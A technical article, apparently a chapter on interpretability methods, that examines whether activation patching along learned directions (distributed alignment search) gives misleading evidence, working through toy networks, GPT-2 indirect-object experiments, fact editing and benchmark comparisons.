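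The new state has the source's value along $v$ and keeps the base's values in every perpendicular direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching a single neuron is the special case in which $v$ is that neuron's axis. To find other directions, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns $v$ by gradient descent so that the patched model gives the intended answer.

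A patch can change the answer only if the activation along $v$ differs between the texts, since otherwise $p_A - p_B$ is zero, and moving the activation along $v$ can change the output. A direction that carries the variable meets both conditions. A mixture of two directions that each meet only one condition can also meet both.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues define the two ingredients for any subspace $U$, and a direction is a one-dimensional subspace. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and let $M_{U \leftarrow u}(x)$ be its output when the part of the activations in $U$ is set to $u$.

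- $U$ is *causally disconnected* if $M_{U \leftarrow u}(x) = M(x)$ for every value $u$ in $U$.
- $U$ is *dormant* if $M_{U \leftarrow u_y}(x) \approx M(x)$ with high probability for inputs $x$ and $y$ drawn from the data, where $u_y$ is the value of $U$ on $y$, but some other value changes the output substantially.

A disconnected direction may vary a lot between texts, but nothing later in the model depends on it. A dormant direction could change the output, but on the data used it never takes a value that does. In the simplest case, its activation is constant. Dormancy depends on the data as well as the weights, so a direction that is dormant on one kind of sentence may matter on another.

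Transformers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The null space of $W_{\text{out}}$, which contains the activation changes that don't affect the layer's output, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions.

Now let $n$ be a disconnected direction and $m$ a dormant one with constant activation, both of length one and perpendicular to each other, and patch along the mixture

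$$v = n\cos\alpha + m\sin\alpha$$

If the activation along $n$ differs by $\delta$ between the two texts, then $p_A - p_B = \delta\cos\alpha$, because $m$ contributes no difference. The patch therefore adds

$$\delta\cos\alpha\; v = \delta\cos^2\!\alpha\; n + \delta\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha\; m$$

The $n$ term has no effect on the output, but the $m$ term moves the model along the dormant direction and can change the answer. Patching along $n$ alone would change the activation but not the output, and patching along $m$ alone would change neither. Patching along $v$ links the two directions because it uses the same vector to measure the difference and to write the change. Makelov and colleagues prove that the shift along $m$ is largest, at half of $\delta$, when the angle is 45 degrees and the mixture has equal parts. The same thing can happen with larger subspaces, for example when the mixture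 includes added directions that hardly vary.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units and outputs one number:

$$h = x\,w_1, \quad w_1 = (1, 0, 1), \qquad y = w_2 \cdot h, \quad w_2 = (0, 2, 1)$$

The hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$, so the network copies its input. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second has an output weight of 2 but is dormant because its value is always zero. The third passes the input to the output.

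Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The diagonal direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ mixes the first two units equally and leaves out the third. Its activation is $5/\sqrt2$ on the source and $1/\sqrt2$ on the base, so the patch adds

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (2, 2, 0)$$

The hidden state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$.

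| What is patched from input 5 into input 1 | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal patch has the same effect on the output as patching the third unit, although it leaves the third unit at 1. The patch shifts the dormant unit by only half of the difference between the inputs, but that unit's output weight of 2 makes up for this. With an output weight of 1, the answer would have been 3.

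More test pairs would not distinguish the two directions. For any base $x$ and source $x'$, the diagonal patch gives the hidden state $\left(\frac{x+x'}{2}, \frac{x'-x}{2}, x\right)$, and the output is $x'$. Both directions would have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

### A test for the illusion and the reply to it

To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split $v$ into two perpendicular parts, one in the null space of the matrix that reads the activations and one in its row space, which contains the directions that affect the matrix's output. They patch along the row-space part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch relied on variation that the model does not use. If the effect remains, that is evidence against an illusion. They also compare how much the activations vary along each part.

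The researchers who developed DAS disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the test to the third unit, the one that Makelov and colleagues regard as carrying the signal. In the toy network the matrix is $w_2$, so the row space is the line through $(0,2,1)$. The third unit's direction splits into

$$(0,0,1) = \underbrace{(0, -0.4, 0.8)}_{\text{null space}} + \underbrace{(0, 0.4, 0.2)}_{\text{row space}}$$

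The hidden states for inputs 5 and 1 differ by $(4,0,4)$, and the dot product of this difference with the row-space part is 0.8. The patch adds $0.8 \times (0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which raises the output by 0.8, to 1.8 instead of 5. The effect mostly disappears, so the test rejects a direction it should have accepted.

Wu and colleagues also give a general reason. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two hidden states, $w$ the output weights, and $v_n$ and $v_r$ the null-space and row-space parts of $v$. The patch changes the output by

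$$(\Delta \cdot v_n)(v_r \cdot w) + (\Delta \cdot v_r)(v_r \cdot w)$$

The test removes the $v_n$ term, which comes from variation in the null space. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is normal, because the inputs produce a limited set of hidden states, here the line through $(1,0,1)$, and that line need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix. A faithful direction will therefore usually have a null-space part. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" for the cases that Makelov and colleagues found, which they call facts about distributed representations.

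Wu and colleagues overstate one part of this argument when they claim that interchange interventions stay within the set of states that inputs produce. That holds for copying the whole hidden state, but usually not for patching a single direction. The states $(1,0,5)$ and $(3,2,1)$ are both off the line, so no input produces them.

Their calculation is correct, however, and repeating it for the diagonal direction makes the test look even worse:

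| | Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | Diagonal, (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row-space part | (0, 0.4, 0.2) | (0, 0.57, 0.28) |
| Change in output from null-space variation | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Change in output from row-space variation | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Output after the full patch | 5 | 5 |
| Output with the row-space part alone, not rescaled | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Output with the row-space part alone, rescaled to length one | 5 | 5 |

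Without rescaling, the row-space part keeps 20% of the effect for the third unit and 40% for the diagonal. By this test, the third unit therefore looks more illusory than the diagonal, even though the third unit carries the signal. Comparing variation is misleading in the same way. With every part scaled to length one, activations differ by 3.58 along the third unit's null-space part and by 1.79 along its row-space part, compared with 2.19 and 1.79 for the diagonal.

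The last row of the table shows the result of rescaling each row-space part to length one. The patch formula requires a direction of that length, and Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching the subspace that the row-space part spans, which implies rescaling. Both row-space parts then become $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, and patching along this direction gives an output of 5, so both original directions keep 100% of their effect and pass the test.

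Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the original code rescales the parts, but claim that this makes the illusory effect even larger. For the row-space patch, rescaling instead removes the effect completely. Their formula for the lost effect does give a larger number with the rescaled parts, 8 instead of 3.2, but it holds only if the two parts add up to the original direction.

So their counterexample doesn't work against the test as Makelov and colleagues describe it. But the toy network doesn't support the test either, because the diagonal direction also passes it.

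### Why a network with one output cannot settle the dispute

The rescaled test gives the same result for both directions because the network has only one output, and the row space of a single list of weights is a line. Every direction that can affect the output has its row-space part on that line, so rescaling turns all of these parts into the same vector or its negative, which gives the same patch.

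A formula in Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), *Whose Effect Is It?*, shows what the test then measures. The effect of patching along a direction $d$ of length one is

$$e(d) = (d \cdot w)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

where $w$ is the gradient of the output, which in the toy network is simply $w_2$. The formula is exact for a linear network and an approximation for others. For the rescaled row-space part, $d = w/\lVert w\rVert$, and the effect is $w \cdot \Delta$. That is also the effect of copying the entire hidden state. The test thus gives the whole-state result whichever direction someone puts into it, and can't distinguish between directions in the same layer.

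It can distinguish them if the layer writes more than one number. Suppose the second and third units write their activations to two separate numbers, and a later step adds twice the first number to the second. The network still has the same hidden units and still copies its input. But the null space of the first matrix now contains only the first unit's direction, and the test gives the results that Makelov and colleagues would expect:

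- The row-space part of the diagonal is the second unit's direction, which doesn't vary. Patching along it leaves the output at 1.
- The third unit's direction lies entirely in the row space, so patching along it still gives 5.

Rescaling doesn't change either result. The full patches also differ in their effect on the two numbers in the middle, which are normally $(0, x)$ on input $x$. Patching the third unit makes them $(0, 5)$, as if the input had been 5. The diagonal patch makes them $(2, 1)$, a combination that no input produces, and the later step still turns it into 5.

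This is closer to an MLP layer in GPT-2, which outputs 768 numbers. There the test separated a suspicious direction from a better one, although the two groups disagree about what the measurements mean. But the example also shows how much the test's result depends on where in the network the researcher applies it. Multiplying the two steps together restores the original $w_2$ and the original tie, although the network computes the same thing from the same hidden units.

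### Rotating the hidden units

Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the three kinds of direction artificial in the toy network. In an appendix they describe the same hidden layer using three other perpendicular directions. The directions then change roles:

| Role | Original description | Rotated description |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the signal | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
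| Disconnected | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, −2)/√6 |
| Dormant | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 1)/√3 |

In the rotated description, the diagonal receives $x/\sqrt2$ and has an output weight of $\sqrt2$, so it copies the input to the output. The third unit has become the suspicious one, since

$$(0,0,1) \approx -0.816\,\frac{(-1,1,-2)}{\sqrt6} + 0.577\,\frac{(-1,1,1)}{\sqrt3}$$

which is a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The definitions of these terms don't depend on the choice of axes, so the third unit's direction was already such a mixture before anyone rotated anything. Being a mixture therefore can't be enough to make a direction illusory.

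Two directions in the toy network are not mixtures of this kind. One is the direction in which the hidden state changes between inputs, $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$. Any dormant part would have to be perpendicular to this direction, so its length would be zero. The other is the direction that the output reads, $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, which has no disconnected part for the same reason. Patching along either gives 5, consistent with Tanyel and Ayvaz's general result that patching along either of these directions has the same effect as patching the whole state. They are among infinitely many directions that produce the right answer in this network.

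Wu and colleagues use a different rotation, which keeps the third unit and replaces the first two with their sum and difference. The network then computes

$$y = x - x + x$$

Here the diagonal carries a copy of the input, but a perpendicular direction, $(-1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, normally cancels it. Wu and colleagues regard this as an example of one network having several valid high-level descriptions. Makelov and colleagues accept that the diagonal can be described this way. On this view, the patch changes one of two cancelling directions without changing the other, rather than activating a dormant direction.

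We cannot use the effects of patching to choose between these descriptions. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the whole state, though again only approximately for nonlinear networks. The sum is 0 + 0 + 4 with the original units, 4 + 0 + 0 with the directions from Makelov and colleagues' appendix, and 4 − 4 + 4 with Wu and colleagues' rotation.

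One way to choose is to add a requirement about the activations. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) presents a method that divides the space into parts that depend on one another as little as possible, and argues that this avoids the illusion. In the toy network, the method should not separate the diagonal from the direction that cancels it, because their activations are always opposite. But it also shouldn't separate the first and third units, because their activations are always equal. The requirement would favour the direction of change, $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, because activations perpendicular to it are always zero.

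### Where one component ends and another begins

Makelov and colleagues' main defence is that a real model has parts, and a rotation that swaps the roles would have to mix activations from different parts. To illustrate this in the toy network, suppose the first two units belong to an MLP layer and the third is the residual stream, which carries the input past that layer. Copying all the MLP's activations from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 gives the state $(5,0,1)$ and an output of 1, so the MLP as a whole has no effect on the output. Patching the diagonal, which lies entirely within the MLP, still gives an output of 5.

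Tanyel and Ayvaz describe the simplest form of this case. The state changes along $(1,0)$, and the output depends only on the component along $(0,1)$, so copying the whole state has no effect. But patching only along the direction halfway between the two changes the output by 1/2.

Now the third unit's direction is no longer an alternative within the same layer, and no rotation of the MLP's own units can give the MLP a net effect. But we can still use such a rotation to describe the MLP as containing two copies of the input that cancel. We therefore have to choose between saying that the MLP takes no part in the task and saying that it contains two signals with opposite effects.

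Makelov and colleagues consider the first explanation more likely, and give several reasons:

- The ingredients should be present in almost any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The layer reads the stream, so its activations differ between inputs, including in the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$. And because $W_{\text{out}}$ normally has full rank, some pattern of activations will write whatever the later component reads. Neither fact requires the layer to have learned anything about the task.
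- Two strong signals that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common.
- Most tasks that researchers have studied in detail involve only a small share of a model's components. If every such direction were genuine, all the MLP layers along the way would be involved.

These are arguments about plausibility, and Makelov and colleagues say they have no definition of the true explanation to compare against. They also acknowledge that researchers have found whole attention heads that partly cancel one another. They defend the boundary between components on the grounds that attention heads seem more important for manipulating text in the prompt, and MLP layers for recalling facts. That supports separating the two in an explanation, but it doesn't prove that every useful variable lies within one component.

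Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers, and they would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. The disagreement is largely about what a successful patch is evidence for. A patch directly supports a label that means only that the direction can control the answer, but it is not enough to support a label that means the model uses the direction to carry the variable, because patching along the diagonal gives the same result in a layer that contributes nothing to the answer.

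Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original study (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version still uses the word "illusion", but it moves the toy network to an appendix and relies mainly on experiments with real models.

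## Checking a patched direction in a real model

Unlike in the toy network, it isn't possible to see from the weights of GPT-2 Small which units pass the input on, so Makelov and colleagues tested patched directions on a task for which other researchers had already traced the signal through the model.

### The indirect-object task

The task is to complete a text that names two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off just before it names the person to whom John gives something. The correct next word is the indirect object, here "Mary". GPT-2 Small gets it right about 91% of the time. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues had worked out how the model does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The signal is mostly about position, in effect "ignore the first name"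 or "ignore the second name", depending on which name occurs twice. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to attend to the other name, which they copy to the output.

The label under test is therefore "position of the repeated name". It has only two values, so a single direction could carry it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Both directions are at the last token, between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. The residual stream has to carry the signal, because everything the writing heads add at the last token passes through it. The signal need not pass through the MLP, and the 2023 analysis had found no significant contribution from it.

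The experiment patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names, for example from "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" into the same text with "John and Mary". The correct answer to both is "Mary". A successful patch transfers the position signal but leaves the names where they are, so the later heads ignore the wrong name and the model answers "John" instead. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not occur in training.

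### Two measures of success

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is here the share of patched runs in which the model answers "John". The other measure, the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), also counts movement toward "John" that doesn't change the answer. Let $D$ be the model's score, or logit, for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Then

$$\mathrm{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D}$$

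Without a patch, $D$ averages about 3.5, which makes "Mary" 33 times as likely as "John". For a sentence with that difference, the measure works out as follows:

| FLDD | Difference after the patch | Probability of "Mary", if only the two names count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 46.7% | 1.9 | 87% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 140.7% | −1.4 | 19% |

Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because several components usually carry the same signal. Four heads write the position signal, so patching one component may leave the answer unchanged even if that component matters. Patching three components together would easily change the answer if each moved the logit difference by 47%.

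Wu and colleagues object that FLDD can be large even when a patch barely changes the model's behavior. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the logit difference falls from 0.020 to 0.010, an FLDD of 50%. But this example requires a model that is almost undecided before the patch. In the indirect-object task, an FLDD of 50% typically means that the odds in favor of "Mary" fall from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The objection is a good reason to report the starting logit difference alongside FLDD, but it doesn't make the figures for this task meaningless.

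### One rejected direction and one accepted direction

Makelov and colleagues also patched the null-space and row-space parts of each direction separately. Their table has no confidence intervals.

| What they patched | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
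| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

They reject the MLP direction as evidence that the MLP carries the position of the repeated name. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its null-space part is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly increases the model's confidence in the right answer. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix of a disconnected and a dormant direction that produces the largest illusory effect. Sentences with different name orders also differ much more along the null-space part than along the row-space part.

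Another check measured what the MLP adds to the residual stream along the direction that the later heads read. In a normal run, this contribution hardly depends on the order of the names, but after the patch it depends on the order strongly and with the opposite sign. The patch therefore makes the MLP write a signal that it does not normally write.

Makelov and colleagues' most telling check used an MLP with random weights. They learned a direction in this random layer and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. The effect was even stronger than that of the direction in the trained layer. Random weights have learned nothing about names, so a direction that works in this place is weak evidence of what the trained MLP computes.

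They accept the stream direction because it passes similar tests. Its row-space part has nearly the same effect as the full direction. This test is less exact than the one for the MLP because every direction in the stream can be read by at least one later component. They therefore count only the 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions that the three name-copying heads can read. Other components can still read the "null-space" part, which has a small effect of its own.

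Two further results support the label more directly. When the order of the names changes, only the heads already known to write the position signal change their contribution to this direction. The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction, along which the attention of the name-copying heads shifts most from one name to the other. Random directions would have a similarity of about 0.03. Makelov and colleagues computed the gradient from what those heads read, without training any patch, so the agreement is unlikely to be a product of DAS.

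### What an accuracy of 4% means

Wu and colleagues point out that GPT-2 solves the task over 90% of the time and that their own work with DAS routinely finds much higher IIA, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the model Alpaca. They therefore read 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, which on this view should not have misled anyone.

They also reran the experiment and got nearly the same result. IIA was about 70% for the best direction in the residual stream and 4% for the best direction in the MLP. It was 11% in the residual stream before layer 8 and 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads. So the two groups agree that attention supplies the position signal and that the MLP carries hardly any of it.

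When Wu and colleagues tested single attention heads, however, they found an IIA of 0% for every head in layer 8, including the two that the 2023 analysis had identified as important. Even together, those two stayed below 20%. Here they conclude that the information is spread over many heads rather than absent. As further evidence, leaving out either of the two heads lowered the accuracy of the rest more than leaving out any other head did. An IIA near zero for one component can evidently mean either that it carries nothing or that it carries only part of a signal. FLDD is more useful for telling these two cases apart, as long as someone also patches the whole component.

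Wu and colleagues' objection to the comparison of activations is stronger. They argue that a difference in how widely activations vary cannot support a causal claim, and cite the finding by Huang and colleagues that neurons can correlate with a concept without affecting the output. The null-space variation is therefore not decisive on its own. The objection doesn't apply to the results for the row-space part or the whole MLP, which come from interventions.

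### Factual recall and fact editing

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed facts in GPT-2 XL. They used 40 pairs of facts that the model knows, covering eight kinds of relation. For a pair such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they learned a direction in an MLP layer to make the model answer "Rome" to the first prompt. Patching along such directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they patched only the row-space part of the direction. Patching the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect.

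They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, which Wu and colleagues call a flawed design. A direction fitted to one pair need not represent anything like "the city where a landmark stands". It may only make the model return the answer from the one source text it was fitted to, and it would probably fail on another landmark, such as the Statue of Liberty. This is a serious objection to any label for these directions, and another reason not to infer from a successful patch that the layer stores the fact. The objection doesn't apply to the indirect-object results, which used new names and sentences.

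A single pair is also the right case for comparison with fact editing, which usually changes one fact at a time. The method that Makelov and colleagues examined, ROME, by Meng and colleagues (2022), permanently changes the output matrix of one MLP layer:

$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + a\,b^{\top}$$

A rank-one edit adds a matrix $ab^\top$, built from one pair of vectors, to a layer's weights. For activations $x$, this adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output. The vector $b$ determines which activations trigger the change, and $a$ determines what the edit adds to the residual stream.

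Now compare this with a patch. Let $u_A$ be the layer's activations on the Eiffel Tower, $u_B$ those on the Colosseum, and $v$ a direction of length one. Patching along $v$ changes the layer's output by

$$\big((u_B - u_A)\cdot v\big)\,W_{\text{out}}v$$

An edit produces exactly the same change on the Eiffel Tower if $a$ equals this vector and $b \cdot u_A = 1$. Every patch along one direction in an MLP therefore has a matching edit, even if the patch works only by activating a dormant direction. Unlike the patch, the edit applies to every token, so one can limit side effects by choosing the $b$ that responds least to typical activations. With this $b$, Makelov and colleagues found that the edits and the patches changed the model's answer at nearly the same rate.

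They also did the reverse, approximating existing ROME edits by intervening along one direction in activation space. The intervention and the edit were very similar in layers 20 to 35. The approximation depended almost entirely on the null-space part of the direction. When they removed that part, the intervention achieved less than 0.001 of the possible increase in the new answer's probability in every case.

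The connection explains why Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. An edit needs activations that distinguish the subject from others and an output that later layers respond to, and most MLP layers along the way provide both. Using a dormant direction to edit a model involves no illusion, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues did not test whether facts that follow from the edited one also changed, so their results don't show how good the edits are in other respects.

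### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

In both tasks, much of the evidence against the MLP directions comes from comparing them with a patch of the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose in their new preprint making this comparison for every learned direction. Whole-state patching has no learned parameters and transfers everything that differs between the two runs at the chosen place, so its effect shows what the model itself passes on from there.

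One might expect a part of the state to have at most the effect of the whole, but the table already contains an exception. The accepted stream direction has an FLDD of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the entire stream. This can happen because of the rule, seen in the toy network, that the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. To derive the rule, let $\Delta$ again be the difference between the source and base states, and $w$ the gradient of the output. To first order, adding a vector $u$ to the state changes the output by $w \cdot u$. Now take a full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, each of length one. Patching along $d_j$ adds $(d_j \cdot \Delta)\,d_j$, and these pieces add up to $\Delta$. So the effects add up too:

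$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} e(d_j) = w \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{n} (d_j \cdot \Delta)\,d_j = w \cdot \Delta = G$$

Here $e(d_j)$ is the effect of patching along $d_j$, and $G$ is the effect of patching the whole state. For the first direction this gives

$$e(d_1) = G - \sum_{j=2}^{n} e(d_j)$$

A part therefore exceeds the whole exactly when the rest pushes the output back. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the state has two numbers, with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$:

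| What is patched | Vector added to the state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction perpendicular to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Patching the halfway direction works better than patching the whole because it changes the second number, which is the same for both inputs. Patching the whole also includes the perpendicular direction, which moves that number back. The halfway direction isn't a purer version of whatever changed between the inputs.

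The same sum can be applied to the 2023 table. The learned MLP direction lies in the plane spanned by its null-space and row-space parts, which have effects of 0% and 13.5%. Patching the whole plane should therefore have an effect of 13.5%, but patching the learned direction alone has an effect of 46.7%. To first order, the perpendicular direction in the plane must then contribute about −33%. For the stream direction, the effects of the two parts add up to 141.4%, and the perpendicular direction contributes less than 1%.

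Makelov and colleagues had effectively measured this with larger subspaces. They learned 100 directions in each place, split each direction into its null-space and row-space parts, and patched the 200-dimensional space these parts span. This space contains the original 100 directions, but patching it no longer lets variation in the null space change the row space. The FLDD fell from 62% to 17% in the MLP and rose from 190% to 200% in the stream.

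### Changing only the training objective

If a location in the model has directions with smaller and larger effects, the training objective determines which one DAS finds. The usual objective, cross-entropy, rewards raising the probability of the source's answer until it is almost 1, regardless of how high patching the whole state would raise it. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to maximize a difference in logits, which has no upper limit.

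Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how much the objective matters in fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They first worked at the readout, the last layer's output at the last token. The model computes its answer from this state alone, so copying the whole state from a run on another input has exactly the same effect as switching to that input. They call this effect $T$, and it is a known standard for every learned direction. They kept 1,168 combinations of model and task, covering grammar, sentiment, facts and indirect objects.

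With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. The median effect was between $1.64\,T$ and $3.00\,T$, depending on the model. A second set of runs started from the same random directions and changed only the objective, which now penalized the squared distance between each patch's effect and the effect of replacing the whole input. The median result was 3% away from $T$.

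It is no surprise that a method aimed at $T$ comes close to $T$. The informative point is that directions with such different effects exist in the same state, and that the choice of objective moves DAS from one to the other. The size of a learned effect therefore can't be a plain measurement of the model. A simple angle also predicts how large the excess can get. If all pairs share one output gradient and $\theta$ is its angle to the average change of state, the largest possible effect of one direction is

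$$\frac{T}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This is about $3.3\,T$ at 79.7 degrees, the median angle for tasks with two possible answers. In models that don't cap their final scores, the predictions were typically within 2% to 6% of the largest effect that a direct search found.

Testing on new examples may not reveal the problem. On indirect-object sentences with two names and unfamiliar templates, the cross-entropy direction still exceeded $T$ in all 13 combinations tested. With twenty names, however, no single direction reached $T$ in any model, although subspaces of 16 or more dimensions always exceeded it.

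### Effects where the whole state has none

Inside a network, the effect of copying a whole state is no longer known in advance, because information also travels through other positions and layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured this effect in six small models at 18,221 places, each a part of a sentence at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them.

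Some information has an effect only together with information elsewhere, so they also looked for the context most favourable to the whole state, patching at most one other part of the sentence in the same layer. At 4,300 places, patching the whole state still had no significant positive effect, but patching the learned direction did. The learned direction's effects at these places were mostly small, with a median of $0.04\,T$, although one in ten was above $0.43\,T$.

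Many of the larger discrepancies arise because a patch can change where the model attends. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classifies a film review as positive or negative. Copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 has an effect of about $0.1\,T$, while patching only the learned direction has an effect of $0.86\,T$. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their values from the unpatched run, the learned direction's effect also fell to about $0.1\,T$. The patch worked mainly by making later tokens attend more to the verb. Across all places where the whole state had no effect, freezing attention removed three quarters of the summed effect of DAS.

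The choice of target also matters here. With a squared-error objective and $T$ as the target, the effect exceeded that of whole-state patching by about as much as it did with cross-entropy. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the measured effect of the whole state in each place as the target, the results were close to that effect.

These findings affect how to read CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues (2024) that ranks methods for locating variables on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS comes first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. The benchmark uses each method's best region in every layer, so DAS might lead because it finds better regions. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models and patched the whole state in the regions where DAS scored best. Whole-state patching scored little or no better there than in its own best regions,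 so DAS's lead came almost entirely from effects that patching the whole state in the same regions doesn't produce.

They also found that the released CausalGym code swaps the token positions of the two sentences, which matters for 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, several simpler methods improved to about the level of whole-state patching, but DAS still outperformed whole-state patching on all 19 tasks in the five model sizes they reran.

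The correction changes what the ranking means more than it changes the conclusions about particular models. In Pythia-1b, the path that CausalGym had inferred for one grammatical task also appeared in the whole-state results. In another published case, a direction for sentiment had scored 109.8% at a place where the whole state scores exactly 100%. The new run gave 114.7%, but with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the excess over 100% could be due to chance.

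The preprint's first-order mathematics has been checked with the proof assistant Lean, but other groups still need to check its measurements. Nearly all its tests of single directions inside networks used models with at most a billion parameters. Its comparison does not settle the dispute about the word "illusion", because it measures only how much of an effect exceeds that of patching the whole state.

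### A three-step check for the GPT-2 directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following check for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching in the same place, in its most favourable context and with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
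3. If the whole state has no positive effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the place.

The 2023 results allow a rough version of this check, using FLDD:

| What was patched | Its effect | Effect of the whole component | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | −8% | none |
| 100 learned MLP directions | 62% | −8% | none |
| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 123.6% | 0.90 |
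| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 123.6% | 1.14 |
| 100 learned stream directions | 190% | 123.6% | 1.54 |

The MLP directions fail at the third step, so their effects are not evidence that the MLP carries the position of the repeated name. The residual stream passes, because copying all of it changes the answer more than half the time. However, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted has a measured effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. This excess doesn't refute the label, which is also supported by the heads that write to the direction and by the direction's similarity to the gradient. But 140.7% is no better evidence for the label than 123.6% would have been.

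Without confidence intervals, a ratio of 1.14 could be due to chance. The table also compares the directions with the whole component on its own. In a more favourable context, the ratio might be lower or the MLP might show a contribution.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also advise freezing attention in every case, but the result would be hard to interpret for this task. The position signal normally works by changing which name the later heads attend to, so freezing their attention would remove the genuine effect along with any excess. A more useful experiment would retrain the stream direction with 123.6% as its target, then check whether the same heads write to it and whether it lies closer to the gradient direction.

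## Writing a new label after the old one fails

A test that refutes a label usually also suggests how to revise it. The examples in the table come from units described in earlier sections.

| Test result | Revision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is active on only part of the concept | Narrow the label | "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" |
| The unit is active on unrelated groups of text | Split the label | "academic citations; English dialogue; HTTP requests; Korean text" |
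| No phrase predicts the activations, but steering has a consistent effect | Describe only the effect | "promotes words associated with reputation" |
| Activations and steering both give clear results, but different ones | Give two labels | "active on 'primary'; promotes 'school'" |
| No phrase predicts the activations, and steering does no more than random directions | Leave the unit unnamed | a number and a list of the tests |

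A researcher who adds an exception after every failure can make almost any label pass the old test, so each new version should be tested on new text. Splitting a label into several topics is especially easy to overdo, because a long enough list covers nearly everything. Excessive splitting is easier to notice with component-based labels, like those of Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, because researchers can check how many activations each component accounts for.

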